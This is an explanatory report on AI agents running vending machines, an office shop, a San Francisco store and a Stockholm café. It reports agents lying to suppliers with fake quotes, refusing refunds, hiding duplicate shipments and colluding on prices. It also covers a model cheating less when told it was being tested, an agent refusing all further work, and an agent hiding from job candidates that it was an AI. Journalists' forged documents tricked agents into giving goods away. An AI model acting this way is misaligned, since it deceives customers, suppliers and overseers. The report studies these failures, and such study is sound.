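Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day. Every morning it receives its sales results. It can read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in a scratchpad and two kinds of database. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Its score is its net worth, which consists of its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale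 prices.

A program decides how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the number of sales to expect at that price, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price changes. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. Too many options can cut sales by up to half. Leaving out the random variation that the program adds at the end, the calculation is roughly:

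sales = B × (1 + e × (p − r) / r) × S × V

Here B is the base number of sales, e is the elasticity, p is the agent's price, r is the reference price, S combines the effects of day, month and weather, and V is the effect of variety.

As an example with invented values, a can of cola has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5. It is a warm Saturday, so S is 1.3, and V is 0.9. The agent charges $2.20, which is 10% above the reference price and so reduces sales by 15%. Sales are 10 × 0.85 × 1.3 × 0.9, or about 10 cans. If the cans cost $0.90 each, the agent makes $13 on them and has $11 left after the $2 daily fee.

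At $3.00 a can, the agent would sell only three cans and have $4.30 left. If it kept the price at $2.20 but stocked only four cans, it would have $3.20 left. Setting a reasonable price and filling the machine are enough to make money, and most people could do both.

### Profits and collapses in the original test

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. One person, who knew nothing about the test beforehand, also played for five hours through a chat window with the same tools. The table shows the results for the person and six of the models.

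| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person by a wide margin on average, partly because the person got through only 67 simulated days. But the model also made more per day, roughly $14 compared with the person's $5 or so. In its best run, it tracked its stock and average daily sales, identified its best-selling drinks and detected that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed.

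Even in that run, the agent kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its storeroom, so much of its net worth was unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash.

All nine models had runs that collapsed, often for trivial reasons. For example, on the morning of the supplier's confirmed delivery date, the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again, but the agents often concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

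In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, so the agent wrote to the FBI's internet crime centre to report the charges as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It then refused to do any more work, stating that the business was dead and the matter was for law enforcement.

Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived since it checked the storeroom. It threatened legal action with 30 days' notice, then shortened the notice until the supplier had one second to pay $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

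The harness probably prolonged these episodes. It prompted an agent to continue its mission whenever the agent replied without using a tool, so an agent that had given up could not stop. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and began narrating its despair as a story. In the story, it checked its inbox, noticed the date on an old email, realised that its goods had arrived and went back to selling them.

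Net worth doesn't show how bad a collapse was. The agent that wrote to the FBI calculated that it had lost $24 in fees and had $476 left. That is also the lowest score of any Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, but it is higher than the average for GPT-4o, which sold 258 items per run. An agent that keeps trading badly can lose much more than one that gives up early and loses only the fee.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

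Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents collapsed because their context windows filled up. For each model, they compared the average day it reached its 30,000-token limit with the average day its sales stopped. The correlation across the nine models was 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse. Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing amount of text could not by itself explain the failures.

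The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro took 111 days to fill its context window but stopped selling after 25. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. This doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, since an agent that does more each day will fill its window sooner and may also run into trouble sooner.

For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context window had filled and the oldest messages had started to drop out, so losing that information may have contributed. The transcripts are better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's view, because many of the collapses they describe began when an agent misunderstood a recent delivery, not when it forgot an old one.

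### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025. By then it was also running real vending machines in offices, seven of them according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and it used that experience to make the simulation messier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes suppliers that quote unreasonable prices or try to replace the product they offered with another. Even honest suppliers now bargain for the best price they can get. Deliveries can be late, a reliable supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds.

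A run now lasts 365 days. The agent still starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, so it would run out of money after 250 days if it sold nothing. Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the agent's final bank balance, normally averaged over five runs. Unsold stock no longer counts toward the score.

The results have improved a lot. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of just over $8,000. The newest figures come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese media report from mid-November, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484. The table combines that report's figures with those Andon Labs published in September.

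| Model | Figure from | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | September | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $5,422 |

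Small differences in this table mean little. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way for GPT-6 Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the first of these. The larger differences don't follow the usual order of the models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects in November but ranked 12th here, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than two older Opus models.

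Running the test can also be expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra for about an eighth of the cost.

### Several machines in one place

In Vending-Bench Arena, a variant of Vending-Bench 2, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and agree on strategy, but each gets its own score. Competition lowers profits. In four games in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, 27% less than when it had no competitors. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930.

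Agents can protect their profits by agreeing not to undercut one another, which is normally illegal for real competitors. Claude Opus 4.6 formed such a cartel in early 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game that summer in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

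This behaviour varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its reasoning and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

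The Arena's rules may encourage some of this. In a round with Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising the company's tests for Anthropic. But agents also collude in other settings. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on prices, although nothing in the instructions suggested it.

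### Lying to suppliers and refusing refunds

Agents have also behaved dishonestly when they had no competitors. Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 met this definition more than once. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. On day 200 of another run, it sent a new supplier a list of prices that it said a previous distributor had charged, each about 79% of what it had really paid.

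GPT-6 Sol lied to a supplier about a competing quote, kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments and refused most customers' refund requests. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, as Claude Opus 4.6 had, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

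The test can reward dishonesty in individual deals, as when Claude Opus 5.5 got a lower price with a fake quote. But agents don't need to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never saw lie, came second in November with $15,515, about two-thirds more than Claude Opus 5.5 made.

### What do the dollars measure?

An ordinary benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once their scores approach 100%. The vending machine simulation scores models by bank balance, which Backlund and Petersson point out has no defined maximum. There must be a practical limit, because a machine with a limited number of slots can sell only so much to a limited number of customers, but no model has come close enough to it for scores to cluster there. In September, Andon Labs found that the record was still rising by about $822 a month.

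A larger balance doesn't necessarily mean better long-term coherence. Andon Labs says the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. The original test was designed to measure that steadiness, which many agents in 2025 lacked. If the leading models now all have it, the differences between them must come largely from the prices they get, which depend on bargaining and searching for suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* still describes the benchmark as a test of long-horizon reliability. Reliability explains the difference between working and failing agents better than the difference between first and tenth place.

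The final balance can't show which of these abilities an agent lacks. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes the same point about business simulations in general. It measures different parts of the operation separately and tracks how performance changes over time. Andon Labs learns some of this by reading transcripts, which is how it found the lies, but none of it appears on the leaderboard.

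The amounts are also hard to compare with human performance. The person who scored $844 played for 67 days under the original rules, without adversarial suppliers, so that result doesn't show what a shopkeeper would earn in a year of the second version. An agent with $16,000 may be excellent at the job or may be missing most of the available profit.

### Models that know they are in a test

Several models have noticed that the business isn't real. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" in its plans. Andon Labs was therefore not very worried by that model's misconduct, since lying to a character in a game harms nobody. In Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, one of Andon Labs' founders counters that it is less clear with models than with people that they reliably separate a simulation from reality. If they can't,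 habits that pay off in the game could carry over to real customers.

Claude Fable 5.2 went further and recalled the benchmark's paper. According to 新智元, it remembered that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. The second version does contain such difficulties, so the suspicion was reasonable, but the model became too cautious. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its poor result, and the model also had trouble keeping track of things.

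A model can also look more honest than it is when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1. The experiment was quick and used only one task, and the researcher calls it very tentative. Together with the vending results, it suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can lower its profits and make it look more honest, so neither result would safely predict how it would run a real shop.

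### Suppliers and customers made of software

If buying prices largely separate the best agents from the rest, the ranking depends heavily on the simulated suppliers. Zhou and colleagues found that language models playing customers are more polite and forthcoming than people, and the same may be true of models playing suppliers. The supplier that matched Claude Opus 5.5's false quote of $1.00 might have been realistic, since real sellers also match rivals' prices, or too obliging. Andon Labs has tried to correct for this by making some suppliers hostile, but it had to decide how many and how hostile, and different choices could favour different agents.

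The simulated customers may be too forgiving as well. Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and the day of the week among the factors that determine sales, but not the shop's reputation. If reputation has no effect, an agent that refuses every refund keeps the money and loses no business. Angry customers in a real office or neighbourhood would tell other people. The dishonest agents may therefore have earned more in the simulation than the same conduct would earn in reality.

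The simulation also guarantees customers. An agent that sets sensible prices and keeps the machine full will always make sales, whereas most new businesses first have to get someone's attention. Andon Labs has begun testing whether agents can do that with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which they think up businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026, its page listed 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes on the day of the order. Together they had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. Ten had sold nothing, and none had made a profit. They may still find customers, and starting a company from nothing is harder than running a vending machine on a busy street.

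## What happened when AI ran a small shop inside an office?

In early 2025, Andon Labs took the code behind Vending-Bench, replaced the simulated customers with real ones, and put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The company's founders told the podcast Latent Space that this took about three days because they could reuse almost everything else.

### A fridge, an iPad and a chat channel

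Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. An agent nicknamed Claudius, powered by Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it for about a month. Anthropic told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder.

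Claudius could search the web and change prices at the checkout. It could also save notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Its customers were Anthropic's employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace chat system.

People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee, and they also played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The agent had real customers, but its email tool could not send real emails, so it never dealt directly with an outside supplier.

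### A month of small losses

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. The steepest drop came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others soon wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it paid. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article, that one day of cube sales in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was worth $900 to $1,000 before those sales, it lost $153 to $170 that day, which was most of the month's loss.

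Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Employees talked it into creating discount codes, and others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic's employees got 25% off, a discount that loses money on anything marked up by less than a third. One employee pointed out that they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

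Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. That sale would have made up about 40% of the month's loss. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer mentioned this. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

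Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, noticed when stock was running low, and started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. Employees immediately tried to make it misbehave, but it refused to supply sensitive goods or explain how to make harmful substances. According to Lewis-Kraus, it also turned down a request for medieval weapons. It was much worse at refusing requests for lower prices.

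On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another company to do the restocking. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

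Claudius then noticed that it was April Fools' Day. It made up a meeting in which security staff had explained that the whole thing was a prank, and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. Parts of the set-up were misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack, but that doesn't seem enough to explain why it said it would wear a blazer.

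Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It also predicted that better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures.

### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

Anthropic's office was one of several with an AI-run shop. By August 2025, more than 500 people had used Andon Labs' seven office machines and spent over $14,000, according to the company's *Safety Report* (2025). The machines had used six models between them. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

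The safety report describes one terrible deal. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the original Claudius used, was holding a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. One customer saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A second customer then offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. The customer told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 bill out of that credit, so he had $49,000 left to spend and the shop had received nothing.

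During the same happy hour, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It didn't compare the promotion's costs with its revenue until somebody asked whether it made financial sense. The agent then estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

Agents also made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and gave the tool's name and settings when one of Andon Labs' founders questioned the claim. Another, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and a safety inspection report.

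Human checks prevented some of the damage. Someone copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only people's names, so it couldn't tell the two accounts apart. Nobody got a laptop at that price, because a person had to approve every purchase. The machines' results are therefore better than the agents would have achieved alone.

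### Phase two

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes better results. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The business, which Claudius had named Vendings and Stuff, had added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London.

The agent had better tools. It could keep records of its customers and orders, browse suppliers' websites and see what it had paid for each item in stock. It could also send payment links to collect money before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person handled every purchase.

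Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

Two more agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats.

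The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports heavy weekly losses across all the shops in April and May 2025, then a profit every week from October. A branded stress ball, the most popular custom product, had a profit margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's name sold at a 50% loss. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser engraver that Andon Labs bought.

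These profits don't show that the shops could have supported themselves. People still stocked the shelves, made the purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals. Anthropic doesn't say how much the cost of that help or of running the models would have reduced the profits.

### What made the shop profitable?

Anthropic changed the set-up throughout the year and didn't test the changes one at a time, so their effects are hard to separate. The evidence is better for some changes than for others.

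Newer models probably helped, but they were not enough on their own. Claude Sonnet 4 was behind the $50,000 credit, and Andon Labs reported no meaningful profits in August. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, just before the run of profitable weeks. That timing is consistent with the better model helping, but the tools and instructions were also improving over the same months.

Anthropic counts the procedures among the changes that helped most. This is plausible because Claudius had lost money on tungsten early on by quoting prices before it knew its costs, and it now had to look up the costs first. That procedure would have been much less useful without the new research tools.

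The case for the chief executive, Seymour Cash, is weaker. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Seymour Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or almost 90% of the total. Anthropic suspects the business may have made money despite its chief executive.

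The founders told Latent Space that Seymour Cash, the chief executive, would start out strict, then make an exception when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. Both agents ran on the same model, so they had the same weaknesses. Some nights they talked until morning, sending each other increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". Seymour Cash also made arithmetic mistakes. In one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

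Discounts fell partly because Anthropic had improved the agents' instructions and employees were getting tired of asking for deals, so Seymour Cash was not responsible for the whole drop.

Clothius was more useful. Anthropic thinks this is partly because it had a clearly separate job, which left Claudius free to focus on food and drink. Judging by these two cases, a second agent helps more when it takes over part of the work than when it supervises another copy of the same model.

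### Onions, thieves and a disputed election

The agents still made serious mistakes in areas the procedures didn't cover. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash replied enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed price and the January price.

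The shop would owe the engineer $60 if onions rose to $0.80, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if they fell to $0.50. The shop would never handle an onion or earn a margin, so the contract was simply a bet on the price, and most shopkeepers would have questioned it. It would also have broken the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts and that few shopkeepers would have known about. Another employee pointed out the law, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal.

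Claudius also handled a report of shoplifting badly. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though nobody knew who they were. It had no authority to hire anyone, but it then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Claudius held a staff vote to choose a name for the chief executive. One employee claimed that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Another claimed to have the support of every employee at Apple, which the founders say earned his suggestion 164,000 votes. Claudius then confused choosing a name with choosing a person and declared Mihir, a member of staff, the new chief executive. Anthropic had to take control back.

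### The Wall Street Journal's three weeks

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had been testing Claudius for months and were losing interest in tricking it, so the company invited The Wall Street Journal to try both versions of the system in the Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern's account, republished by the newspaper To Vima, begins in mid-November. Stern stocked the machine herself. Because it had no sensors or locks, customers paid on the honor system.

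The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7, as phase one had. It enforced its rules strictly while only a few people were in the Slack channel, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. Over more than 140 messages, one persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero.

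It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, the newsroom got the second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to lower prices or take special orders. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. After the two agents discussed this at length, Seymour Cash accepted it, and everything was free again.

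This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two phases, because both versions faced the same customers. The second version resisted for a while before a more elaborate trick worked, which suggests some improvement. But the journalists had already had a week of practice, and the model and the chief executive changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Whatever made Anthropic's own shops profitable did not protect the system from people determined to exploit it.

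Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up with conversations. Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

### Why real customers were harder than simulated ones

Customers in Vending-Bench buy according to a formula, so they can't ask for a discount or claim to be on the board. Andon Labs had expected the office agent to do the same kind of work as in the simulation, studying which snacks sold well and trying new ones. The company hadn't planned for special orders, but these became most of what people wanted from the shop.

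The founders had wanted Claudius to act like a business owner, who might stock an unusual product once five other people had asked for it. It behaved more like an assistant and tried to fulfil each request as it came, probably because models are trained to please their users. The work was also harder to organise because ten customers might be discussing ten orders at once, and a single agent had to switch between them whenever somebody replied. In phase two, Andon Labs ran several copies of Claudius in parallel, with some shared memory, so that each could concentrate on one conversation.

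One objection is that these customers were unusual, since most people buying a drink don't forge board minutes or argue for 140 messages. Andon Labs reports that people tried to trick its agents several times a day at every site, and accepts that this may make the tests less realistic. A machine in a hospital corridor might have lost much less money than the one at the newspaper.

This objection applies more to the newsroom's free PlayStation than to phase one. Nobody tricked Claudius into turning down $100 for a $15 pack of drinks, inventing a payment account or promising to deliver goods while wearing a blazer. The tungsten craze began as a joke, but a shopkeeper who checked the cubes' price could have made good money from it.

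The staff also helped the agents in ways that strangers might not. They pointed out the free Coke Zero, the onion law and the minimum wage, and some reminded the agents that they were supposed to make a profit. The shops also had curious customers a few steps away. An office full of AI researchers therefore tested the agents' judgment unusually hard but was fairly easy in other respects. A public shop would probably have fewer customers trying to trick the agent, but one person who found a way to get free goods could keep using it or tell others.

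### The office machines in 2026

The founders told Latent Space in mid-2026 that most of the leading AI companies now had one of these machines. The agents had moved to the latest Sonnet model and could order from Amazon themselves. Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it had less need of a strict boss. Seymour Cash had started running new projects, such as selling mystery boxes, while Claudius handled daily requests.

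The agents still got in each other's way. In one case, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour Cash would order it. Claudius was already checking out, didn't read the message in time, and reported that it had just bought the item.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". A year in, he doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson has an obvious interest in the machine's success and gave no accounts to support his claim. The claim also applies only to a small office machine, since the founders said at about the same time that models still did far worse in their simulation than a decent human would.

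Fortune, which published the article, ran its own trial before a conference in Arizona. About 25 of its editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to buy things for attendees, and tried hard to break it. Vendo refused to supply guns or marijuana. It also rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff, although a similar trick had worked at The Wall Street Journal six months earlier. This is a sign of progress, though one forged letter is a small test.

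Vendo had more trouble with the routine work of handling orders. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ended up ordering everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

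## What happened when AI managers ran a public shop and a café with human staff?

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent in charge of each. These businesses had to attract strangers, and their agents had to hire and manage people. In Project Vend, the office machines had served curious colleagues nearby, and Andon Labs' staff had done the physical work.

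### A shop full of candles

The shop, Andon Market, is in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits itself. It then gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted the shop would be profitable within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely. SFist (2026) reports that they didn't expect the business to be lucrative at all.

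Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) lists Luna's tools as a corporate card, internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. With these, Luna designed the branding, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It found painters on the review site Yelp, as Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* describes, though it also looked for one in the wrong country.

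Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna did not tell some candidates it was an AI, because it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. In *What happens when AI runs a store*, from the newsletter Sources, one employee said that her interview went smoothly, but that she found it jarring that Luna mentioned being an AI only towards the end. The shop was ready on opening day, but Luna had failed to schedule anyone to work in it.

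The stock puzzled early visitors. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes empty front windows, no sign outside, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many shapes and scents. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) found no idea behind the selection and predicted that most of the income would come from tourists buying souvenirs, such as $28 mugs with the shop's logo. The shop has too few employees for the pay gap in that headline to show whether the agent treats women worse in general.

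Buying something takes longer than in an ordinary shop. Nothing has a price tag, so the customer picks up a telephone handset by the till and tells Luna what they want. Luna gives the price and enters the sale, and the customer taps a card to pay. The human staff could easily handle sales themselves, but Andon Labs told Sources that it requires the call because it wants people to experience buying from an AI. The employee who spoke to Sources said customers most often used the call to ask for a discount.

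By late April the shop had lost around $13,000, according to Accounting Today. If half the price of a $28 mug were profit, Luna would have to sell about 18 mugs a day just to pay the rent, before wages, stock and the fees for running the model.

### The first dismissal

In August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan's account of the conversation logs, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee repeated warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employment contract.

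Andon Labs eventually intervened by asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the employee was still right for the job. Luna recommended firing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

Headlines about an AI firing a person therefore exaggerate Luna's part in it. Andon Labs chose when to raise the matter, and its request that Luna reread the attendance rules and reconsider a frequently late employee strongly suggested an answer. The case is better evidence of a failure to act, because Luna kept issuing warnings about the lateness but didn't move on to the next step until somebody asked. Pandey (2026) similarly concludes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that agents have difficulty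 acting without a direct prompt.

The delay may not have been bad for anyone except the business. Some people would prefer a boss who offers months of warnings and training. But if Luna delayed only because it had forgotten its policy, employees can't rely on getting the same treatment next time.

### Five months in

A reporter from the local news site SFGate visited the shop in September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes his article at length. The shop is well placed for foot traffic, but it was empty when he arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon. When he asked Luna for an Olipop, a soda in the shop's fridge, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Luna corrected itself after he explained.

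Screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent was $37,500, which leaves only $2,500 for stock, building work and the wages of two full-time employees. Sales didn't cover the model's fees, so they can't have paid for the rest. The balance must leave out some of the costs, or Andon Labs must have paid some of them separately.

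Slashdot also quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview with one of the clerks, who said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Luna kept track of deliveries and wrote to suppliers. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its instructions, for example when it asked him to check something in the back and he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off. In the first hour of his shift that day, two customers came in and took free pins and stickers, but neither bought anything.

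### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs wanted to add European bureaucracy to the experiment, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, a summary of the company's own post. It signed a lease in Stockholm and handed it to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, puts the starting budget at $21,000. Mona's short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details.

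Mona did well at setting up the café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it read the lease and drew up a prioritized list of tasks, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It also arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

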